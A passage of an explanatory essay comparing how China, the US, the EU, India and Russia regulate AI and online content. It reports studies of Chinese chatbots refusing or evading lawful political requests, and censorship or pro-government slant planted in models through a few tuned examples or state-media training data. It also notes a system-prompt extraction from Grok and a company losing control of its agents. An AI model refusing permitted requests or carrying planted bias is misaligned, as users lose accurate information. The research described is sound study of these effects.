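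Many parents outside China would welcome such protections, but the rules' list of forbidden content starts with national security, subversion and separatism, as summarised for Chinese readers in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026). Self-harm comes next, followed by privacy, harm to minors and emotional manipulation. Providers must also complete a safety assessment and file their algorithms, as chatbot makers do.

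China still has no comprehensive AI law. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time, but mostly in general terms. Sheehan predicted in 2023 that China would keep issuing rules for particular uses of AI while laying the groundwork for a national law. The companion rules fit that pattern.

### The official case and the human-rights objection

Article 1 of the 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in Digital Policy Alert's version, gives their purposes as healthy development of the technology, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. A defender of the rules could argue that a chatbot answers millions of people at once, many of whom take a fluent answer for a fact, and that a false rumour or an ethnic slander can lead to violence before anyone corrects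 it. On this view, the government is responsible for public order, so it should act before the harm and not leave the decision to companies that profit from attention. The defender could add that the government has the right to make that decision for its own territory, without adopting the values that foreign developers built into their models. Chinese officials call this principle "cyber sovereignty".

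Human-rights advocates accept that states may restrict some speech. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but not ratified, allows limits that are clearly set out in law and necessary to protect such things as public order or other people's rights. Advocates object that "harming the national image" is too vague to meet that standard, and that embarrassing a government does not injure the public. The officials who write these rules also belong to the system the rules protect from criticism, and no independent court can overrule them.

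The official case for the rules is convincing when they cover fraud, pornography and chatbots that encourage self-harm, but much less convincing when they cover facts about the state's own conduct. Pan and Xu point out that people who already know about a forbidden subject lose little when a chatbot avoids it. People who ask in order to learn lose the most, because they may not notice that anything is missing.

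### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, some in 2023 and others in 2025. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0–2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, however, were wrong about as often as the American models.

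The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't be the whole explanation. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect. This timing is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM was developed at a university, which may have made its developers less cautious. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved the cause.

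In a newer experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in versions that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). In English, the Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about the foreign democracy and 29% of those about the invented place. The American models refused 23%, 0% and 0.3% respectively. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but declined to do the same for Chinese cities.

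The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests that involved mobilising others, compared with 33% of those that only expressed a view. They even refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less tolerant than those censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. That may reflect companies' caution more than state orders, since a company risks more by allowing a forbidden answer than by blocking a harmless one.

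A test that counts only explicit refusals can record evasive answers as help. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and those about the foreign country shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20. But 23% of the answers to political requests avoided the task without refusing, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English.

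Chinese models also differ from one another. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how 19 models from several countries handled ordinary political claims and claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the ordinary requests and 18% of the China-critical ones. For ten of the 19 models, compliance dropped by less than 10 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claim was critical of China.

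### Training data, tuning and filters

A slanted or missing answer can come from a model's training text, from later tuning by its developer, or from a filter the company runs around the model. Anyone who wants to use a Chinese model elsewhere needs to know which, because the filter stays on the company's servers, while the effects of training and tuning are in the model's weights.

Chinese state media can also influence American models through their training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched CulturaX, a public collection of text for training models, and found 3.1 million Chinese documents that matched state-coordinated media. These made up 1.6% of the Chinese documents, but up to 24% of those that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. The researchers then gave Llama-2-13b, an American model, extra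 training on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons.

They then looked for the same effect in commercial models. Human judges compared answers to equivalent questions in Chinese and English without knowing which language each answer came from. In 75% of comparisons, they rated the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. Fortune (2026) notes that this does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models. State media is plentiful and free to copy, while censors have deleted much of what would balance it. Solomon Messing, a co-author, has since reported that newer models complete state media phrases from memory at substantially higher rates than the models in the original study.

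Training data doesn't easily explain refusals, however. American models were trained on some of the same Chinese text, yet they almost never refused Pan and Xu's questions. Deliberate tuning is a more likely cause, and DeepSeek's R1 offers the clearest evidence. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that on sensitive subjects it skipped this step and either refused or, far more often, gave a stock statement of the official position. It did so even when run on private computers, where DeepSeek's filters don't apply.

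A developer could build in this kind of censorship with very little tuning. Naseh and colleagues tuned a small model on 1,000 ordinary training examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely changed. The experiment doesn't show what DeepSeek actually did. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used a method for comparing two models' internal workings and found a pattern in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 linked to agreement with the Chinese government.

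Filters are easier to identify, because the same model behaves differently on another company's servers. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions about company reports through its developer's own service but answered all 20 through another host. Eight of the refusals concerned the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contained nothing political, so those refusals were probably mistakes. Error messages can also reveal a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's service on 646 sensitive topics in Chinese, and some requests returned only the message "Content Exists Risk".

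Most studies of hosted services can't separate the effects of the provider's filters from those of the model's tuning. Liu and colleagues, for example, counted a block by the provider's filter as a refusal, so their 86% figure does not describe the model's weights alone.

### What persists when the models run abroad

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and run. China's rules no longer apply if the new host does not serve the mainland public. The downloaded model runs without the original company's filters, but any behavior trained into the weights remains until someone changes it.

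How much censorship remains depends on the model and the language. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 censored but American models classified as harmless. When they translated the questions, R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. DeepSeek-V3, running on Microsoft's cloud, censored about 13% of the English questions. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers censored 0.3% or less, which shows that a model can learn from another model's answers without picking up most of its censorship. Because the researchers chose questions that R1 had already censored, these figures don't measure how often R1 censors in general.

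The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, found a similar difference between languages. It reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of a set of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The centre has an interest in the result because its work supports a policy of promoting American AI, but the independent studies also found differences between languages.

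China Media Project ran a much smaller test in 2025. It asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's R1 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 named no programmes and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested several, including government-sponsored ones. The group reached DeepSeek's model through an outside host, so its answer probably came from the model's weights rather than DeepSeek's filter. The test used one question in one language, with no foreign model for comparison, and can't show how common such answers are. Asked separately about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that no such process exists.

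Users abroad may never learn that a product runs on a Chinese model, and Chinese speakers who have left the country are especially exposed. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* warns that models could expose the diaspora to a kind of manipulation that once mainly harmed people inside China. A company that builds on open weights can retrain the model to reduce censorship. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 on 40,000 questions covering about 300 censored topics, and its version showed none of the original's refusals or stock answers on Naseh and colleagues' questions. Before other companies could address the problem, they would have to detect it by testing the model in every language their customers use.

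## Where content rules end and political control begins

Governments outside China also limit what chatbots and platforms may tell people, and they usually describe their rules as protection. Some of these rules protect the public, and others mainly protect the people in power. Five questions help to tell them apart:

- Does the rule target a viewpoint, or does it apply whatever opinion the content expresses?
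- Does it define the forbidden content in advance, clearly enough for a company to know what to remove?
- Does it protect users and other members of the public, or does it protect rulers from criticism?
- Can an independent court overturn a decision?
- Do officials press companies to remove lawful speech?

A ban on AI-generated images of child abuse does well on every question. China's filing rules do badly on most of them, because their political categories are vague and no independent court can overrule the regulator. Most other countries' rules are harder to classify.

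### The American order against "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump issued on 23 July, lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids it to slant answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

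Trump's stated reason was accuracy. He cited an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings because its developer had put diversity first. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people and admitted that it had got them wrong, so the complaint had substance. Supporters can add that a government choosing its own software isn't censoring anyone. The order leaves the private market alone, and it directs officials to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

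But the order targets a viewpoint. It treats "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of DEI and gives no example of a right-wing dogma. The two principles can also conflict. If a civil servant asks whether employers discriminate by race, the model could truthfully describe experiments in which they did, and an official could still object that the answer incorporates "systemic racism".

The Office of Management and Budget's later guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats the principles in more neutral wording, without the phrase "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask how the model performed on political bias tests, what its filters block, and whether the developer changed it to satisfy a foreign regulator. The question about foreign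 regulators would cover changes made for the EU as well as for China. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and barely scrutinises existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, took three attempts to write its own contract clause. Its March 2026 draft still named DEI as a dogma, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). That draft asked contractors only to make "commercial efforts" to comply, and the stricter June draft removed this qualifier, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, replied in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that many contractors can't guarantee a model's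 neutrality. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to the draft, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

GSA's final clause, in effect since 19 October 2026, drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. The final clause therefore sounds less political but gives officials more discretion. The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. On 20 October it reminded its buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them template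 contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

### How "trust and safety" became a partisan term

Content moderation divided American politicians before chatbots became popular. The US District Court for the District of Columbia summarizes the history in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). In 2020, a platform attached a fact check to one of Trump's posts about postal voting, and he responded with an executive order condemning "selective censorship". After he left office, a House subcommittee demanded documents from researchers who studied disinformation. One of its targets, the Stanford Internet Observatory, lost its funding and leadership and wound down. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he described the previous administration's work against misinformation as an effort to suppress speech.

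The complaint had some basis. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in 2024 that Biden officials had repeatedly pressed the company to remove posts about Covid-19, including humour and satire. Much of that speech was lawful, so the pressure fails the last of the five questions. In the same year, the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over similar pressure because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law.

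The dispute reached immigration policy in May 2025, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners who "censor Americans". He objected to officials who threaten people with arrest for posts written on American soil or demand that American platforms "adopt global content moderation policies", as quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces new visa restriction policy for foreign nationals who censor Americans*. The State Department first used the policy in July, against a Brazilian Supreme Court justice and several of his colleagues.

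In December an internal cable extended the policy to ordinary employees. It told consular officers to search the work histories of skilled-worker visa applicants for "content moderation, compliance, and trust and safety", and to try to declare anyone who had done such work ineligible. Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026) points out that this could exclude someone whose job was to keep child abuse images off the internet.

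Later that month Rubio barred five Europeans: the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four leaders of organisations that work against online hate or disinformation. He accused them of having "led organized efforts to coerce American platforms", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State Department imposes visa sanctions for alleged censorship*. France and Germany called the bans intimidation (Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025)).

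In July 2026 the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy while the case continues. The court accepted that the government may protect Americans from foreign officials who use state power to silence them. But it found that the policy probably discriminates by viewpoint, because a foreigner who called for less moderation would have had no comparable reason to worry. The government's lawyer told the court that people with no link to a foreign government had "nothing to fear", but could not show that the barred researchers and campaigners had such a link. The suspension still stands, and the parties are waiting for a ruling on its exact terms, according to *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, a case page from the Knight Institute, one of the groups that brought the suit.

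American politicians still agree on some content rules. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, including images made with AI. The parties mainly fight over misinformation and hate speech, where people disagree about what is false or hateful.

### The same work as a legal duty in Europe

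In Europe, trust and safety teams do work that the law requires. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 is meant to create a "safe, predictable and trusted online environment". It defines illegal content as whatever EU or national law already prohibits, such as terrorist propaganda or, in Germany, Holocaust denial, and it contains no list of banned opinions. A platform that removes a post must tell the user why, and the user can then complain to the platform, go to an independent dispute body or sue.

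Disinformation is usually legal in the EU, so the DSA deals with it indirectly. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess how their services could harm elections, public debate, public health and other interests, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. A platform might label a fake video of a candidate, for example, or stop recommending it. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The law also covers AI built into a large platform. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with its chatbot, Grok.

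Kaye (2026), in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*, writes that Europe acted because neo-Nazi groups and Russian proxies had used social media for more than a decade to stir up hatred of migrants and minorities, and because Europeans remember where racial incitement can lead. Kaye, a former UN expert on free expression, says flatly that European law involves no censorship or viewpoint discrimination.

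His claim is easier to defend for illegal content than for disinformation. "Negative effects on civic discourse" is vague, and a company that fears a large fine may suppress lawful posts. Officials can also threaten companies with the law beyond what its text allows. In August 2024, shortly before Elon Musk interviewed Trump on X, Breton published a letter warning Musk about his duties under the DSA. The Commission distanced itself from the letter, and Breton left office the following month.

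However, the evidence of censorship is weak. When the Commission fined X about $140 million in December 2025, Rubio called it an attack on the American people, but X was fined for breaking transparency rules, not for refusing to delete anyone's opinion. The State Department had reportedly looked for member states misusing the DSA to censor online content and found "no evidence".

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 gives platforms similar duties to reduce illegal content and protect children, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Parliament dropped a planned duty covering content that is legal but harmful to adults after critics said it would lead to censorship. Under the December cable, someone who had spent years helping a company obey this law could have lost a US visa for that work.

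### India: fast removal and an active judiciary

India's rules on synthetic media took effect on 20 February 2026. Platforms must label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, whatever their message, though routine editing is exempt. They must also remove illegal material within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36 hours. The government said people were using deepfakes for fraud, fake intimate images and election manipulation.

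The three-hour deadline causes more difficulty because it gives a platform almost no time to decide whether an order is lawful, so the platform will usually obey first. The person who posted a video can go to court later, but the election it was about may be over by then.

Indian officials have also tried to use content rules to protect the government itself. A 2023 rule let a government fact-checking unit label online claims about the central government's business as false. Platforms that kept those claims up risked losing their legal protection. The Bombay High Court struck the rule down in 2024.

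That February, Google's Gemini told a user that some experts described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist, and a minister accused Google of breaking the law. In March the technology ministry told companies to get permission before offering unreliable AI models to the public. It dropped the requirement two weeks later after start-ups and investors objected.

### Russia: when criticism itself is a crime

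In March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia added Article 207.3 to its Criminal Code. The article punishes spreading "knowingly false information" about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison. Its supporters in parliament said it would protect soldiers from lies. Many democracies also punish some harmful falsehoods, so the stated aim alone is not enough to tell whether the law is a content rule or a means of political control.

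The wording of Russia's Article 207.3 describes the army as being used to protect the country's interests and maintain "international peace and security". Anyone who reads it has to accept the government's account of the war before asking whether a statement is false. Courts have generally treated the Defence Ministry's statements as the truth. In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for a YouTube broadcast about the killing of civilians in Bucha. In 2023 the Constitutional Court declined to hear challenges to a related ban on "discrediting" the army.

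These laws apply to a company that runs a chatbot in Russia, although Russia did not write them for AI. If its model described the killings in Bucha as independent investigators have, the company's staff could reasonably fear prosecution.

| | Targets a viewpoint? | Defined in advance? | Protects whom? | Can an independent court overturn it? | Pressure on lawful speech? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
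| US order on "woke AI" and later guidance | Yes in the order, less in the guidance | Loosely | Federal users, by its stated aim | Yes, at least in principle | Yes, on models sold to agencies |
| US visa policy | Probably, a court found | No | American speakers, by its stated aim | Yes; a court suspended it | Yes, on people who favour moderation |
| EU Digital Services Act | No | Illegal content yes, other risks loosely | Users and the public | Yes | Indirect |
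| India's synthetic media rules | No | Mostly | People depicted, voters | Yes, but usually after removal | Possible, because of the deadline |
| Russia's Article 207.3 | Yes | Only in form | The army and the government | Not in practice | Little need, because criticism can be a crime |

As the Russian case shows, asking about pressure on lawful speech is little help when a government can outlaw any criticism it dislikes. It is more useful there to ask whom a rule protects and whether a court can overturn it. In the American cases, the question about viewpoint is the most useful.

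### Do all states control AI content?

A defender of China's rules could use these cases to argue that other governments do the same thing and are less open about it. The argument has five steps:

1. Every state bans some content in the name of safety.
2. States also influence lawful content through purchasing, pressure and threats.
3. The officials who decide what counts as harm have political interests.
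4. No neutral standard separates harm to the public from harm to the government.
5. Therefore all states control AI content for political ends, and they differ only in degree.

Every state bans some content, but that alone is weak evidence of political control, since a ban on child abuse images gives no party an advantage. The evidence that democracies also influence lawful content is stronger than their governments tend to admit. Examples include the "woke AI" order, the pressure over Covid-19, and the EU's ban on the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in March 2022. EU governments imposed that ban through sanctions, without first asking a court to find any particular broadcast illegal. Officials also have political interests, which is the usual reason for placing legal limits on them.

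The claim that no neutral standard exists is the weakest step in the argument. Lawyers reply that a standard can be useful without being perfectly neutral, and give as an example the human-rights test, which requires restrictions to be clear and necessary. People who disagree about politics can still agree that "intimate images published without consent" is clearer than "harming the national image". Some terms that democracies use, such as "ideological dogmas" and "civic discourse", also fail the clarity requirement.

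Judicial review provides a second reply. Judges in Washington and Mumbai ruled against their own governments in disputes about who may label something false or call it censorship. Courts are slow, however, and sometimes side with the state. The EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT in July 2022. The American visa policy was 14 months old when a court suspended it, and by then some researchers had narrowed their work, stopped speaking in public or made plans to leave the country. Even so, a late or uncertain remedy is better than none, and a government that sometimes loses in court has to consider that risk when it writes the next rule.

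The third reply is pluralism, meaning that people have several independent sources of information. An American who distrusts one company's chatbot can use another's, read a hostile newspaper or vote for the opposition. In China, every chatbot offered to the public must satisfy the same regulator, and the people who would report on the regulator's mistakes are censored too. Pluralism can decline, though. If a few companies supply nearly all the models and each wants federal contracts, the government's preferences could affect what everyone reads.

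The conclusion that states differ "only in degree" is partly right. Many of their tools are similar when compared one at a time, and some American and European measures fail the same tests as China's rules. But this comparison leaves out how people can get rid of a bad rule. People who can sue, find the missing information elsewhere and help vote the government out have several ways to correct a mistake, while in China or Russia officials can block all of them. That difference is large enough to matter, whether it is called one of degree or of kind.

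### Refusals that no government ordered

A company can also withhold information without an order from the state. In March 2024, before India's general election, Google began blocking Gemini from answering many questions about elections there, saying it was acting "out of an abundance of caution". The government had made threats over the answer about Modi only weeks earlier, but Google had announced similar limits for American elections the previous December, so the timing is weak evidence that the threats led to the restriction. Outsiders often can't tell whether a refusal comes from the company's own caution or from fear of officials.

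Refusals can also serve the company. In February 2025, users found that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Trump or xAI's owner, Musk, of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. The instruction did badly by the standards applied to state rules, because it protected two powerful people from criticism and xAI had not announced it.

Techdirt argues that only a state can censor and that a private company's moderation is an exercise of its own freedom of association. American constitutional law largely supports this view. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of what to show as the platform's own expression, and warned that governments may not change that choice to achieve what they consider a better balance. The legal distinction is sound, because xAI can't imprison anyone for using another chatbot, but it doesn't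 help a user who never learns that an answer left something out.

Users discovered the Grok instruction because they could get the model to reveal its system prompt. Disclosing system prompts is therefore a useful remedy that doesn't require officials to decide what a model should say, and it is the most defensible part of the "woke AI" order. But the order asks vendors to disclose them only to the government, and the public would benefit from seeing them too.

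Governments may be tempted to go further and override a company's refusals. According to LexBlog, GSA's March draft would have forbidden contractors to withhold answers because of their own discretionary policies. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the final clause takes precedence over any conflicting company policy or terms of service. An agency can fairly complain if a model it pays for won't summarise a lawful document, but the same wording might let it demand answers that a developer withholds because it considers them dangerous.

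## Safety as national security, and the demand for access to the technology

Officials who want to override a company's refusals often have another kind of safety in mind, that of protecting the nation from a rival with better AI. They tend to call this "security". Many developing countries worry more that a few countries and companies will shut them out of AI, and that safety rules will make this possible.

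### From safety institutes to security institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Peter Kyle, the British minister responsible, said the institute would not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", according to a commentary by the think tank ORF Middle East. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that this position reversed a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation.

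Most of the institute's other work continued. It still tested whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and it added a team on crimes such as fraud and child abuse. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. "Security" in the British name therefore includes most of what catastrophic-risk researchers call safety, including accidents that involve no attacker, and the change mainly excluded the concerns of fairness scholars.

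The American institute, which had worked with other countries on common tests, changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept its voluntary agreements to test companies' models, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks. But it also had to assess foreign models for threats such as back doors, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

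The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. A tester that answers to the president's staff may find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses a favoured company or delays an important model.

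Kraus considers Trump's return a major cause of the shift but not the only one. France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, when it hoped its start-up Mistral would catch up with American companies. In Washington, some Republicans had also come to see "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Kraus accepts that the term sometimes covered misinformation, diversity and climate change. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended removing all three from the government's guidance on managing AI risks.

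### The American position in 2026

Supporters of the administration's policy argue that the country with the best AI will have the strongest military and will set the terms on which others use the technology. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not, they say, the leading models would come from firms that answer to the Communist Party. They therefore argue that a rule that delays American models makes the United States less safe.

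President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme' as Amodei and Altman head* (2026) reports that he called proposals for international oversight a "globalist scheme". The administration had already offered other countries an alternative in June, at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged governments to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies rather than try to build every layer of the technology at home. A country that follows this advice depends on its partners to keep supplying the technology.

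The federal government tests AI models, but companies decide whether to take part. An executive order asks them to show the government powerful new models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). In August, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). It had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about*, 2026).

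Later that month the administration announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone. When a test is unpublished, the public has little besides that faith to rely on.

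Trump has responded to demands for new rules by arguing that existing powers are enough. On 24 September he posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Earlier that month he had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

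Existing law can deal with a person who uses AI to commit a crime, but it is poorly suited to accidents. The main federal law against hacking requires intent, as Australia's does, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack on Hugging Face.

When officials have wide powers and few published standards, companies also can't easily tell a safety decision from a political one. Roytburg reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in an essay to develop better models more slowly. Trump responded by calling the existential threat from AI a "hoax", claiming "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and singling out Amodei.

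The argument about China is stronger, because one country's pause would not bind another and a government has good reason to worry about a hostile army with better AI. But a lead over China would not have prevented the July attack, in which an American company lost control of its own agents.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed in early 2026 about who may set limits on military AI. The company had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon wanted to use its model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. When it refused to drop these exceptions, Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using its products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label associated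 with suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

The Pentagon argued that surveillance and weapons were already subject to law, and that a private company should not be able to veto a lawful military decision. An officer who relies on a model during an attack needs to know it will work. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable to choose targets alone. It also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, which can combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

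The Pentagon had a good argument about authority, since Americans can vote out a president but not Amodei. That argument justifies buying from another supplier, which the Pentagon could do, as OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours. The designation went further by pressing other defence contractors to stop using Claude in their military work and by treating a supplier's safety limits as a security threat.

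Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under a separate law while that case continued. Relations remained poor. In September Roytburg cited the designation and the delayed release of Anthropic's Mythos model as examples of the administration using its power against the company. The Federal Trade Commission issued its demands for documents and testimony in October.

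Both sides were concerned with safety. The Pentagon wanted to protect soldiers and the country from an unreliable supplier, while Anthropic wanted to protect civilians from unreliable weapons and unchecked surveillance.

### Exclusion as a harm

For a country without a leading AI company, lack of access to AI can be a danger too. Suppose a model can read chest X-rays accurately in a district that has no radiologist. If a safety rule, an export ban or a high price keeps the model out, some patients will die of diseases it would have found. Nobody will report those deaths as AI incidents. Lack of access also weakens national security, because attackers can use advanced AI against a country whose defenders can't get it.

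AI came up in 128 of 194 statements to the General Assembly in September 2026, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, collected the positions of governments outside the West and China. Several of them treated access as the main issue:

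- Nigeria said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." It acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war but stressed health care, education and farming.
- The Democratic Republic of the Congo said that the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide" and backed a proposed fund to help countries build AI skills and capacity.
- South Africa wanted an African role in shaping the rules and more processing of minerals in Africa.
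- Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.
- Barbados said that a technology affecting every state needs rules that every state has had a chance to shape.

South Africa and Congo connected AI to the minerals they supply. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, so it is already part of AI's supply chain, though it has little influence over the models. African governments had set out a similar programme before. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 treats AI mainly as a means of development but also covers its risks, and a declaration adopted in Kigali in 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for African AI.

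Latin American governments disagree about how to regulate AI. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the Assembly that control over AI innovation gives some people the power to limit what others can create. He promised not to regulate pre-emptively and to limit the liability of companies that operate AI agents. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in 2024 that would place stricter duties on riskier systems, much as the EU does. Milei and Nigeria's government both reject a cautious approach, but Milei worries about state control and Nigeria's government about missing out on the technology's benefits.

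India wants to build its own AI models. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN that each nation has a right to develop models and ways of using them that fit its own goals. The government subsidises computing power for Indian researchers and start-ups, supports models in Indian languages, and announced a safety institute in 2025 that works through universities and other partners. India presented access as a central theme of the summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. It also joined Pax Silica that month, forming closer ties to the American supply chain while claiming to speak for poorer countries.

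These governments therefore agree more about the complaint than the remedy. Cheap access to an American or Chinese model would help a hospital soon, but the supplier could raise the price or withdraw the model. A national model would give a country more control, but many countries can't afford one. A seat in the negotiations costs little but provides no computing power.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

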